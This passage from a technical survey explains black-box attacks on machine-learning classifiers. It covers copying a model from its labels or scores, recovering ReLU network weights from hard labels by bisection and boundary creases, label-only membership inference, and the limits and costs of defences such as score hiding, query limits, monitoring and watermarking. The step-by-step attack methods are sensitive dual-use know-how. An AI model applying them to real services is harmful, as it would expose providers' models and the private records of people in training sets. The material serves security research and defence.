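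Tramèr and colleagues measured the difference on small models trained on public and synthetic data. The table gives the average number of queries and the share of test inputs on which the copy agreed with the target.

| Target | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
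| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% |

Hiding the scores thus multiplied the number of queries needed by 20 to 100. Choosing inputs near the copy's boundary clearly helped with both kinds of logistic regression, but was little better than choosing random inputs for the neural networks. The copies of these networks also agreed with the originals slightly less often on random inputs (98.2%) than on test data. Ordinary test inputs often lie far from the boundary, where even a rough copy can give the same label as the original, so high agreement on them is weak evidence that the two are functionally equivalent.

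These networks were tiny by modern standards. In larger image classifiers, scores also indicate how classes resemble one another. Scores of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat" show that the photograph resembles both, whereas the hard label is just "dog". This extra information should matter most when the attacker's images don't really belong to any of the target's classes.

### When the attacker lacks the right images

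Papernot's attacker began with a few images of digits, but the attacker in *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) knows neither the training data nor what the classes mean. This attacker submits random photographs from an unrelated collection and trains the copy to reproduce the scores that come back. A bird classifier might receive a picture of a car and return 0.23 for "finch" and 0.13 for "jay". These scores are useless for identifying the car, but they show how the classifier responds to certain shapes and colors. *Knockoff Nets* reports making a reasonable copy of a commercial image analysis service for as little as $30.

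The attack relied heavily on scores. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) retested it, and the CIFAR-10 results also appear in the comparison tables of *Attackers Can Do Better*. With 100,000 queries to a target that was 94.6% accurate, the copy reached 88.2% accuracy when trained on scores and 53.6% when trained on labels alone. Later attacks made better use of labels. One reached 83% accuracy with 30,000 unrelated photographs, when the target's accuracy was 92%.

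The right images make labels far more informative. Oliynyk and colleagues submitted three sets of images to the same CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 93.61% accurate, and trained the same type of copy on the labels it returned. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but harder pictures. The artificial images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The table shows each copy's fidelity on CIFAR-10's test images.

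| Images submitted | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Artificial | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

A thousand CIFAR-10 images produced a better copy than 45,000 artificial ones. Active learning narrowed this gap a little. With 10,000 artificial images, it raised the copy's accuracy by 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the target. With 1,000 or 5,000, it sometimes made the copy worse, perhaps because the early copy was too inaccurate to be a good guide to which images would be useful.

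Scores still help when the attacker has the right images. Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy using scores from 1,000 queries and methods that also learn from images the attacker never submits. The copy achieved 91.4% fidelity to its target, a different CIFAR-10 network with 95.75% accuracy.

In *Thieves on Sesame Street* (2020), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues queried services built on the language model BERT with nonsensical sequences of words, and found that these sequences were effective for training a copy. The copy started as a pre-trained language model that had already learned a good deal about English, so it only had to learn the task from the services' answers. Attackers copying image classifiers get a similar advantage by starting from networks trained on ImageNet.

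### Letting a generator invent the queries

In a data-free attack, the attacker submits no real inputs and instead uses a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into images. The attacker alternates between training the generator to produce images on which the copy and the target disagree and training the copy on the target's outputs for those images. As the copy learns to match the target on these images, the generator has to produce different ones.

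When the target returns scores, the attacker can adjust the generator by measuring how small changes to an image affect those scores. Small changes rarely alter a hard label, so in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022), Sanyal and colleagues adjusted the generator with the copy's gradients instead of the target's. This works better as the copy comes to resemble the target.

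A generator trained this way may settle on one kind of image that the copy confidently calls "ship", leaving the copy with nothing to learn about the other classes. The method therefore penalizes a lack of variety, a feature that the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls class-diversity regularization. If āⱼ is the average score that the copy gives class j over a batch of generated images, training tries to reduce

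L = Σⱼ āⱼ ln āⱼ

Lower values of L mean more variety. With ten classes, L is 0 if every image falls into the same class with full confidence, and −ln 10 (about −2.30) if the classes are equally represented.

This attack used 8 million queries, or 160 for every image in the target's training set, to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. The copy reached 84.5% when trained on labels and 91.2% when trained on scores. In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, the best label-only result from generated images was 87.9%, also with 8 million queries. The 2026 survey describes a later method that saves queries by generating examples near the decision boundary and reusing them.

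Oliynyk's team reached 78.5% accuracy using active learning and 10,000 images generated with Stable Diffusion. Sanyal's label-only attack scored 6 points higher but used 800 times as many queries. Oliynyk's attack is only loosely "data-free", because Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of real photographs. The attacker also had to know the target's data domain to generate images resembling those the target was built for.

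*DiMEx* (2026) also starts from a pre-trained image generator. It searches the compressed codes that the generator turns into images, so even the first queries look like real images. Its query budget is typically below 100,000, and the target may return either labels or scores.

An attacker without real test images also has trouble knowing when to stop, because they cannot tell which version of the copy is best. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports that a copy's accuracy rises and falls during the attack, probably because the generator keeps producing different kinds of images. Their method trains the generator to change less from round to round, which made the accuracy steadier on four image datasets.

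Testing the copy on generated images can greatly overstate its accuracy. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a copy trained on 45,000 generated images scored 95% on held-out generated images but 77% on CIFAR-10. With CINIC-10, the attacker would have underestimated the copy's accuracy, measuring 71% when it scored 89% on CIFAR-10.

### Which results can be compared

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers evaluate extraction attacks. They found 97 papers on copying a model's behavior and concentrated on the 47 about image classifiers. They sorted these by the attacker's data (four kinds), the output the attacker has (three kinds), and whether the attacker has the target's architecture or a different one, which gives 24 combinations. They argue that a comparison is fair only within a combination. No combination contains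 more than 11 papers, and a quarter contain none.

Even within a combination, missing details can make a comparison unreliable. Only 18 of the 47 papers mention whether the copy started from pre-trained weights, and only 7 mention this for the target. "Data-free" can mean that the attack used no real data at all, or only that the copy wasn't trained on any. A reported query count may be the attacker's limit or the number the attack needed, and it may leave out queries used to check the copy's progress. A copy's accuracy of 85% means little unless the paper also gives the target's accuracy. Transferability is the hardest measure to compare, because the largest allowed change to a pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 of the full scale across the papers that reported it.

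By these standards, the most reliable results come from experiments in which one team changed a single factor. Tests of the same attack with scores and with labels meet this condition, as does the comparison of CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and artificial images. The gap between 8 million and 10,000 queries does not meet it, because the two attacks had different generators and targets, and the one with fewer queries also used a copy pre-trained on ImageNet.

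The review also raises doubts about how far the results generalize. Forty-five of the 47 papers tested classifiers of CIFAR-10, handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, and none used the most advanced image architectures of the time. Work outside image classification was too scattered to support general conclusions, so the high fidelity reported for CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve against a modern text classifier. The review cites a survey of practitioners in which most deployed models could not be queried from outside. Unlimited access was common among the rest, but some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries, while most of the image experiments used 10,000 to 50,000.

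### Defences and their cost to honest users

Hiding the scores is the simplest defence. It makes the attack harder, but honest users can no longer distinguish a close call from a clear one. A clinic that sends low-scoring scans to a specialist could no longer tell which ones to send. Rounding the scores is a compromise. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to protect multi-class logistic regression. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack using labels alone.

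Query limits work best against generators that need millions of answers. They do little against an attacker with the right images, since 1,000 queries were enough for 82.5% fidelity in the CIFAR-10 experiment. A limit low enough to prevent that would also stop honest customers from sorting a few thousand photographs. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, which weakens per-account limits.

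Some providers may prefer to look for suspicious behavior. *PRADA* (2018) monitors the distribution of a user's successive queries and raises an alarm when it departs from normal use. *D-ADD* (2025) similarly compares the distribution of each account's queries with what the provider expects. The main drawback is that people with unusual inputs would set off false alarms. Attackers can respond by submitting natural images of the right kind. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a monitor could not flag these images without also flagging ordinary customers, but they did not test this against a working monitor.

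Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) write in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that spreading queries over many accounts also gets around this kind of monitoring. Their defence links the random choices a generative model makes when answering different accounts, so additional accounts bring in less new material. An ordinary classifier has no such choices to link, because it always gives the same label to the same input.

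A provider can alter its answers with less harm to users when the service returns scores, because it can distort the scores without changing the top class. Users who need only the label are unaffected. When the service returns only labels, any alteration that misleads an attacker gives someone a different answer, usually a wrong one. *Attackers Can Do Better* tested two defences that changed about 1% of the labels. One slightly altered the inputs, and the other used a region-based classifier, which takes a vote over points around the input. In most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than one percentage point. This is unsurprising, since about 44,550 of the 45,000 labels were unchanged.

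Oliynyk and colleagues conclude from these tests that no existing defence of this kind can stop label-only copying of image classifiers. Two defences tested at a single strength are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Changing many more labels might work, but it would make the service less useful to everyone. Another approach is to give wrong answers only to inputs that look unlike the training data. That could disrupt attacks that use unrelated photographs, but honest users with unusual inputs would also get wrong answers.

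Watermarking is meant to prove copying after the fact. A provider can return chosen wrong labels for a few of the inputs a user submits, record them, and later check whether a suspect model repeats them. If an unrelated model has an independent one in ten chance of giving each wrong label, its chance of matching all the labels on ten inputs is one in ten billion. Honest users who send the marked inputs also get wrong answers.

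A watermark works only if it survives in the copy, and it may not, because copies tend to smooth out the target's mistakes. An attacker can also discard suspicious answers or train the copy further on clean data to weaken the mark. If the attacker keeps the copy private, the watermark is useless because the provider has no suspect model to test.

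## Can a network's weights be recovered from labels alone?

A trained copy can match most of the target's labels even when its weights are very different. Some attackers want the target's actual weights, or other weights that give the same answer for every input. A few hundred labels are enough to do this for a small linear classifier. Deep networks are much harder, and by late 2026 researchers had completed the whole attack only on very small trained networks.

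### A linear classifier

A linear classifier with d inputs computes the score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b and returns 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. Its decision boundary is flat: a line for two inputs, a plane for three. The score is zero everywhere on the boundary, so each boundary point gives the attacker one equation:

w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b = 0

An attacker can calculate the weights and the bias, up to a common factor, from d boundary points in general position, meaning that none of the points' equations follows from the others. One known label then determines the factor's sign.

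In the earlier example, a classifier returns 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The boundary points (1, 0) and (0, 1) give w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ + b = 0, so (w₁, w₂, b) is a multiple of (1, 1, −1). The label of (1, 1) is 1, so the multiplier is positive. Its size stays unknown, as with logistic regression, because every positive multiple gives the same labels. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts an extraction as complete if the copy's raw output equals the target's times a fixed positive constant.

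With 20 input dimensions, the attacker needs 20 boundary points, and finding each by 20 steps of bisection takes 400 queries in total. The searches also need 21 starting points in general position, with both labels among them, which brings the total to 421 queries. This is close to the minimum of 400, because the boundary depends on 20 independent numbers, each specified to 20 bits, and a two-class answer gives at most one bit.

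### Bends in the boundary

Most of this research concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is 0. As long as no neuron switches between these states, the network acts as a linear function and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary normally bends where a neuron switches.

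Suppose a network with two inputs and three neurons computes the score

2 − 2·max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

and returns 1 if the score is positive. On graph paper, the inputs labeled 1 fill a hexagon. Each of its six corners lies on a line where one neuron switches.

| Neuron | Where it switches | Corners on that line |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁) | x₁ = 0 | (0, 2) and (0, −2) |
| max(0, x₂) | x₂ = 0 | (1, 0) and (−2, 0) |
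| max(0, −x₁ − x₂) | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | (1, −1) and (−2, 2) |

An attacker who sees only labels can trace the hexagon by bisection and find its corners. Researchers call these corners intersection points, or dual points, because they lie on both the decision boundary and a neuron's switching line. The line through the corners (0, 2) and (0, −2) is x₁ = 0, so the first neuron's weights must be a multiple of (1, 0) and its bias 0.

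The attacker must also work out which corners belong to the same neuron. This is difficult with two inputs, because a line can be drawn through any two corners. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface that folds along straight creases. Two creases made by the same first-layer neuron lie in one plane, while two unrelated creases almost never do.

The attack by Carlini and colleagues applies this idea to any number of inputs:

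1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a boundary point.
2. Find a second boundary point nearby, and follow the straight line through both until it leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent there.
3. Measure how the boundary tilts on each side of the bend. To do this, move the input slightly along one axis, and use bisection to find how far it must move along another axis to return to the boundary. Repeat for every axis.
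4. Calculate where the two flat pieces meet, which gives the crease.
5. Group the creases that belong to the same neuron and solve for its weights.

For a network with 3,072 inputs, step 3 takes 3,071 bisections on each side of every bend. The task is easier for an attacker who sees raw outputs, because the slope of the output changes abruptly wherever a neuron switches. An attacker who sees only labels may get "dog" both before and after the switch, and so can detect only switches that occur on the decision boundary. The attack cannot find the weights of a neuron that has no effect on the boundary's shape.

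Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate the second layer's input for any input to the network. A second-layer neuron switches on or off along a surface that is bent in the space of original inputs but flat in the space of first-layer outputs, so the same method works again. However, an inactive neuron outputs 0, so a bend found while it is inactive gives no information about the next-layer weights attached to that neuron. The attacker therefore needs bends at which different neurons are active. In an experiment by Carlini and colleagues, a few thousand bends were enough for the early layers, but later layers could require millions.

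### Which side of the line is active

The corners of the hexagon do not show on which side each neuron is active, because max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁) both switch at x₁ = 0. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a negative number preserves their ratios but reverses the neuron's active side. The next layer can compensate for a wrong positive factor, but a wrong sign changes what the network computes, and the attacker cannot move on to the next layer until every sign is right. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 neurons would take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

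Carlini and colleagues avoid this search by walking along the boundary in both directions from a bend until a neuron in a later layer switches. On the active side, the neuron under study passes its changes on to later layers, so values there change about 1.2 times as fast as on the inactive side, and a later neuron tends to switch sooner. The attacker repeats the test at many bends, each time counting a vote for the side with the shorter walk as the active one.

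Single votes are often wrong. In the second layer of the test network, later neurons changed faster on the active side at 96% of bends for the average neuron. In the third layer the figure was 82%, and for the worst neuron there it was 59%. If a share ½ + δ of the votes favours one side, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of votes needed to keep the risk of a chance result below α:

N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

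For a risk of 1%, a 65% majority takes about 100 votes and a 55% majority about 920.

### From four neurons to 832

Before 2024, researchers who extracted weights from raw outputs regarded hiding those outputs as a defence. Chen, Dong and colleagues showed that labels are enough in principle, although their method handled only two-class networks. They estimated that a network with n neurons in k hidden layers would take about n·2^(n² + n + k) steps. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and 5 × 10³⁴ for ten neurons. They extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters (weights and biases) within hours. But according to Carlini and colleagues, these networks had at most four neurons, so nearly all the parameters must have been weights on the inputs.

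Carlini and colleagues reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. They recovered most neurons' weights to 18 or more bits of precision and got every sign right. The first layer, which is the easiest to recover, held 84% of the parameters. Finding the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and they estimate that finding the signs would take another 8.5 hours.

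These figures come from tests of separate steps, with several parts of a real attack left out:

- The 16 hours exclude the grouping of bends by neuron. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a simple version, comparing a million bends in pairs, would take weeks.
- The program calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's own formula instead of measuring it through queries.
- For each layer, the program started from perfect knowledge of all the earlier ones.
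- The sign test started from bends and tilts that the program already had.

The target was also a weak classifier, with 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and leave a complete attack through queries to future work.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, call the sign recovery on this trained network a white-box implementation. It read neuron states from inside the model, so measurement noise never produced a false bend. They also discuss a later version of the paper by Carlini and colleagues, which does contain a complete label-only attack, on an untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. That network was built with weight vectors perpendicular to one another and biases that made each neuron active for about half of the inputs. According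 to Ito and colleagues, this makes the signs much easier to find.

### The dispute over polynomial cost

The attack by Carlini and colleagues is supposed to take polynomial time, meaning its running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size. An exponential running time might instead double with every added neuron or layer. Later work found two steps at which the running time can still become exponential.

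One problem is that some neurons hardly ever switch between active and inactive. In 2025, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons per hidden layer, on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They fed in random inputs and measured how often each neuron was active. For the neurons in each layer that stayed most consistently in one state, the probability of the other state fell exponentially with depth.

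They also searched for a million bends and found that the number from each neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that activate the neuron. This value is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time, and about 0.000002 for one that is inactive on one input in a million. An attacker would have to collect roughly 250,000 times as many bends to see the second neuron switch as often as the first.

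The copy can leave out a neuron that is almost never active with little effect, because that neuron's output is nearly always 0. But a neuron that is almost always active affects every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left one out, the error in the next layer's weights shrank at first as they added more bends, then levelled off.

Their remedy is cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always active acts as a linear function, so its weights merge with those of the next layer. The attacker recovers the combined weights from bends caused by next-layer neurons, and removes the always-active neuron's ReLU in the copy. If several neurons are always active, the attacker cannot separate their individual weights, but does not need to.

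The copy is correct as long as these neurons stay in their usual states. If m neurons each leave their usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − mε. For 20 neurons and an ε of one in a million, that is 99.998%. The answer to the dispute therefore depends partly on the attacker's goal. Recovering every weight can take exponentially many queries, but making a copy that is right on nearly all inputs of the kind the attacker submitted may take far fewer.

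The other problem is the sign test. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the walking method on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. In layers 3 to 7, only about 53% of the votes were right. The method got nine of the 64 signs in the seventh layer wrong, and one of those errors ranked 20th in confidence. An attacker who trusted only the 19 more confident answers would have to try up to 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) combinations for the other 45 signs. The walking method had worked for all 832 neurons in the earlier test, but that network had half as many hidden layers.

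Two papers from September 2026 compare the boundary's tilt on the two sides of a bend instead of using the walk. At the hexagon's corner (0, 2), the boundary is 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 on the right and x₂ = 2 on the left. The extra term 2x₁ comes from the first neuron, which is active on the right. In general, a neuron's own weights contribute to the boundary's tilt only on the side where the neuron is active, so that side tends to have a stronger tilt in the neuron's direction.

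This test can also mislead. The second neuron, max(0, x₂), is active above the corner (−2, 0), but the boundary there is x₁ = −2 because the third neuron's contribution cancels the second's. Below the corner, the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = −2, so x₂ appears only on the inactive side. The attacker still has to combine evidence from many bends, but can reuse the bends collected while finding the weights.

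Tang and colleagues report that about 70% of the votes from their version of this test were correct in the deep layers. They combined the test with an algebraic method and recovered all 512 signs of the CIFAR-10 network without an exponential search. They supplied the correct earlier layers and the current layer's weights up to sign, and calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's parameters.

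Ito and colleagues tested their version on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. With 50 bends per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs, and a further check corrected the other four. The walking method found 337, but it normally uses 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron, so the comparison mainly shows how much less data the new test needs. This experiment also supplied the exact weights and earlier layers.

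### The first complete attacks on trained networks

Even an attack that runs in polynomial time can be impractical. Grouping the bends by neuron was a major obstacle until August 2026, when *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster method. The original method runs a slow calculation on each pair of bends to test whether one neuron could have caused both. The new method first makes a rough estimate, at each bend, of the responsible neuron's weights. Two bends from the same neuron should give nearly parallel estimates, which the attacker can check by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original method.

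Chen, Tang and colleagues also tested the architecture of the 935,370-parameter network, recovering the first layer's weights up to sign in 6.4 hours and those of 238 of the 256 second-layer neurons in another 4.2 hours. They used the network's internal gradients to help find the bends, so the attack still did not rely on labels alone. Extrapolating from a small sample, they estimate that the old method would have needed about 94 years for the first layer alone.

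In September 2026, Ito and colleagues carried out every step through label queries on networks trained on real data. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

The attack found false neurons in deeper layers, because bends from a later layer can line up as if one neuron in the current layer had caused them. It checks each candidate by calculating where else the boundary should bend and querying the target there. It fills in some missing weights by searching for more informative bends, and others by cross-layer extraction.

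| Target | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Same label on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four hidden layers | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six hidden layers | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The agreement in the last column may not carry over to real pictures, because Ito and colleagues measured it on 100,000 inputs whose 784 values they drew from a Gaussian distribution. These inputs are images of random noise, with about half of the pixel values below zero, and they look nothing like digits or clothes. The four neurons missing from the copies of the six-layer networks were active for at most 1% of these inputs, but might be active more often for real pictures.

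The recovered weights are better evidence that the attack worked. When each neuron's weights were scaled to length 1, every recovered set was less than 0.00001 from the true one. Some disagreement remained even in the four-layer MNIST copy, which had all 64 hidden neurons. Numerical errors are the most likely cause.

The number of queries would rule out this attack on most real services. At 1,000 queries a second, 5.3 billion queries would take about two months, and 106 billion would take more than three years. The four-layer networks have only 13,546 parameters, so the attack used around 390,000 queries per parameter. Almost all the queries were used to collect bends, at roughly 265,000 queries per bend.

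### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Chen, Tang and colleagues group bends by kernel instead of by neuron, so bends from different parts of the image help to recover the same weights. They tested the method on LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. Using only labels, they recovered both convolutional layers in 12.7 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. Earlier attacks on max-pooling networks required raw outputs.

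The LeNet-5 attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how to infer it from patterns in the recovered weights. A neuron in a convolutional layer uses only a small patch of the image, so its weights for all other pixels are zero. In an image 28 pixels wide, for example, a 2 × 2 kernel produces nonzero weights at positions i, i + 1, i + 28 and i + 29. This pattern shows the kernel's size, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. Repeated values show which neurons share a kernel. Liu and colleagues recovered the convolutional architecture of every network they tested, from raw outputs or labels, with a few additional queries.

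### What the attacks assume

Apart from the architecture, the main assumptions have changed little since 2024:

- The attacker can submit any list of real numbers, including ones that no real image would contain.
- The network calculates with high precision, usually 64 bits.
- Its neurons use ReLU, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces.

Many image services would break the first assumption, because an ordinary image file stores each color value as one of 256 levels. Bisection along a single value therefore ends after about eight steps. Carlini and colleagues instead started their CIFAR-10 experiment on signs from inputs with values between −5 and 5, although the network's training images had values between 0 and 1.

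Text interfaces are even less suitable, because text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps. At best, bisection finds two sentences that differ by one word and receive different labels, which gives the attacker two inequalities instead of an equation.

For a very simple text classifier, the inequalities implied by its labels may be enough to estimate the ratio of its weights. Suppose a linear classifier counts words, with a positive weight a for "fun", a negative weight −b for "dull", and no bias. If it labels four "fun"s and three "dull"s negative, but five "fun"s and three "dull"s positive, then b/a lies between 4/3 and 5/3. Longer texts would narrow the range further, so a service that limits input length also limits the precision of the estimate.

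This approach does not extend to the language models behind most current text classifiers. BERT's attention layers, for example, multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so the decision boundary is curved even in the space of numbers that represent the words. Without flat pieces, the attacker cannot calculate the creases needed to recover individual neurons.

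## What do labels reveal about the training data?

Labels can reveal facts about a classifier's training data as well as about the classifier itself. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training set. Model inversion builds an input that represents a class, such as the face of someone a recognition system can identify.

Simply knowing that a person's record was in the training set can reveal sensitive information about them. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train this model also learns that the person has cancer.

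### The simplest test

Classifiers usually do better on examples they have seen in training than on new ones. The simplest label-only test therefore guesses "member" when the classifier labels a record correctly and "non-member" when it doesn't. Researchers call this the gap attack, because its success depends on the gap between training and test accuracy. On a balanced set, with as many members as non-members,

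attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

Suppose a classifier is 100% accurate on its training data and 80% accurate on new data, and the attacker tests 100 members and 100 non-members. The attack correctly identifies all 100 members. The classifier also labels 80 of the non-members correctly, so the attack wrongly counts those as members and gets the other 20 right. It is right 120 times out of 200, or 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

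The attack's false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags as members, is 80%. If 10 of 1,000 candidates were members, the attack would flag about 802 people, including all 10 members.

### Testing how firmly a label holds

The gap attack cannot separate members from non-members when the classifier labels both correctly. Stronger attacks rely on the fact that training tends to leave more room between a training example and the decision boundary, so a member's label should survive larger changes. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured this in several ways, using the voting and boundary-distance techniques from adversarial attacks:

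- The augmentation attack submits an image along with slightly rotated or shifted versions. A rotation test needs three queries, and a shift of d pixels needs 4d + 1. A small neural network then guesses membership from which versions the classifier labels correctly.
- The noise attack adds random noise many times and counts how often the label stays correct.
- The boundary attack uses HopSkipJump to estimate the distance to the boundary, usually with 2,500 queries. It guesses "member" if the distance exceeds a threshold, and counts the distance as zero if the original label is wrong.

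To choose the threshold or the amount of noise, the attacker trains a "shadow model" on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, they can check which settings best separate those records from others.

A simple model shows why distance can replace a confidence score. In a two-class logistic regression with score p and weights w, an input's signed distance from the boundary is

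distance = ln(p/(1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input, sorting records by distance gives the same order as sorting them by score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected this to hold roughly for deep networks too, and their results support it. On CIFAR-100, the boundary attack was 88.0% accurate and an attack using scores 88.1%.

The gap attack was already 83.5% accurate on that network, which implies that the network's training accuracy was 67 percentage points higher than its test accuracy. Like most of the early experiments, this one used small training sets and badly overfitted models, which had memorized their training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. On handwritten digits, where the gap attack was 53.2% accurate, the boundary attack reached only 57.8%.

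The team also tested four kinds of tabular data, using the noise attack with 10,000 queries per record. The table gives accuracy on balanced sets. MemGuard, in the last column, is a defence that alters the scores.

| Training data | Gap attack | Noise attack, labels only | Attack using scores | Attack using scores, with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
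| Purchases | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| Locations visited | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% |

The noise attack outperformed the attack using scores on purchases and came close to it in every other case. On census records, the noise attack did no better than the gap attack, and the attack using scores did little better.

In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020), Li and Zhang independently developed a boundary attack that needs no shadow model. They set the threshold by measuring the boundary distance of 100 images made of random pixels, which were certainly not in the training set. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the average distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members.

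The attacks' success was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. On the same network, the boundary attack reached 0.82 with 131 queries per image, and using more than about 2,500 queries improved it little.

In Li and Zhang's other method, the transfer attack, the attacker extracts the model by training a copy on the target's labels, then checks how well the copy's scores fit each candidate's true class. The AUC on the same network was 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. The copy was not trained on the target's training images, but its scores for them still differed from its scores for other images. Someone who extracts a model may therefore also get some information about its training data.

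### Why hiding the scores is not enough

MemGuard adds noise to the confidence scores to mislead membership attacks, without changing which class scores highest. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this approach confidence masking. As the table shows, MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to chance accuracy but did not change the accuracy of the noise attack. Li and Zhang found the same on CIFAR-10, where MemGuard lowered the AUC of a score-based attack from 0.87 to 0.52 but left their boundary attack at 0.87.

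MemGuard leaves every label unchanged, so an attack that reads only labels gets the same answers with or without it. *AdaMixup* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) confirms this on three of four datasets. On the fourth, CIFAR-10, it reports that a label-only attack's accuracy rose from 78% to 82% with MemGuard, which is hard to explain except as an error or random variation between runs.

Effective defences have to change what the model learns. In tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, only two defences consistently reduced membership leakage: strong L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, and differentially private training, which limits the influence of each record and adds noise to the training steps. Both made the classifier less accurate, but starting from a network pre-trained on other data recovered much of the lost accuracy.

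Data augmentation, a common remedy for overfitting, can make a model leak more about its training data. Training a CIFAR-10 network on shifted copies of its images raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and made the boundary attack less accurate. But the augmentation attack became more accurate, because the network had also learned the shifted copies of its training images. A smaller gap between training and test accuracy therefore does not prove that a model leaks less.

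### Few queries and few false alarms

An attack can have decent average accuracy and still fail to identify any single member of the training set with confidence. Recent papers therefore report the detection rate at a low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker sets the threshold high enough that only one non-member in 1,000 is flagged, then measures the share of members that are still flagged. Random guessing would flag 0.1% of members.

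By this measure, the older label-only attacks were barely better than guessing. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, argue that this is because some images are far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on them. A plain photograph of a ship may be easy for any classifier. Their method, DHAttack, therefore compares each image with itself:

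1. Submit a set of similar images to the target and record the labels. This takes 20,000 queries, but only once.
2. Train 256 shadow models on those labels, leaving out the images to be tested.
3. Move the candidate image towards a plain white image in 30 equal steps, and note the step at which the target changes its label.
4. Do the same on every shadow model, and fit a normal distribution to the results.
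5. Calculate how unusual the target's result is in that distribution.

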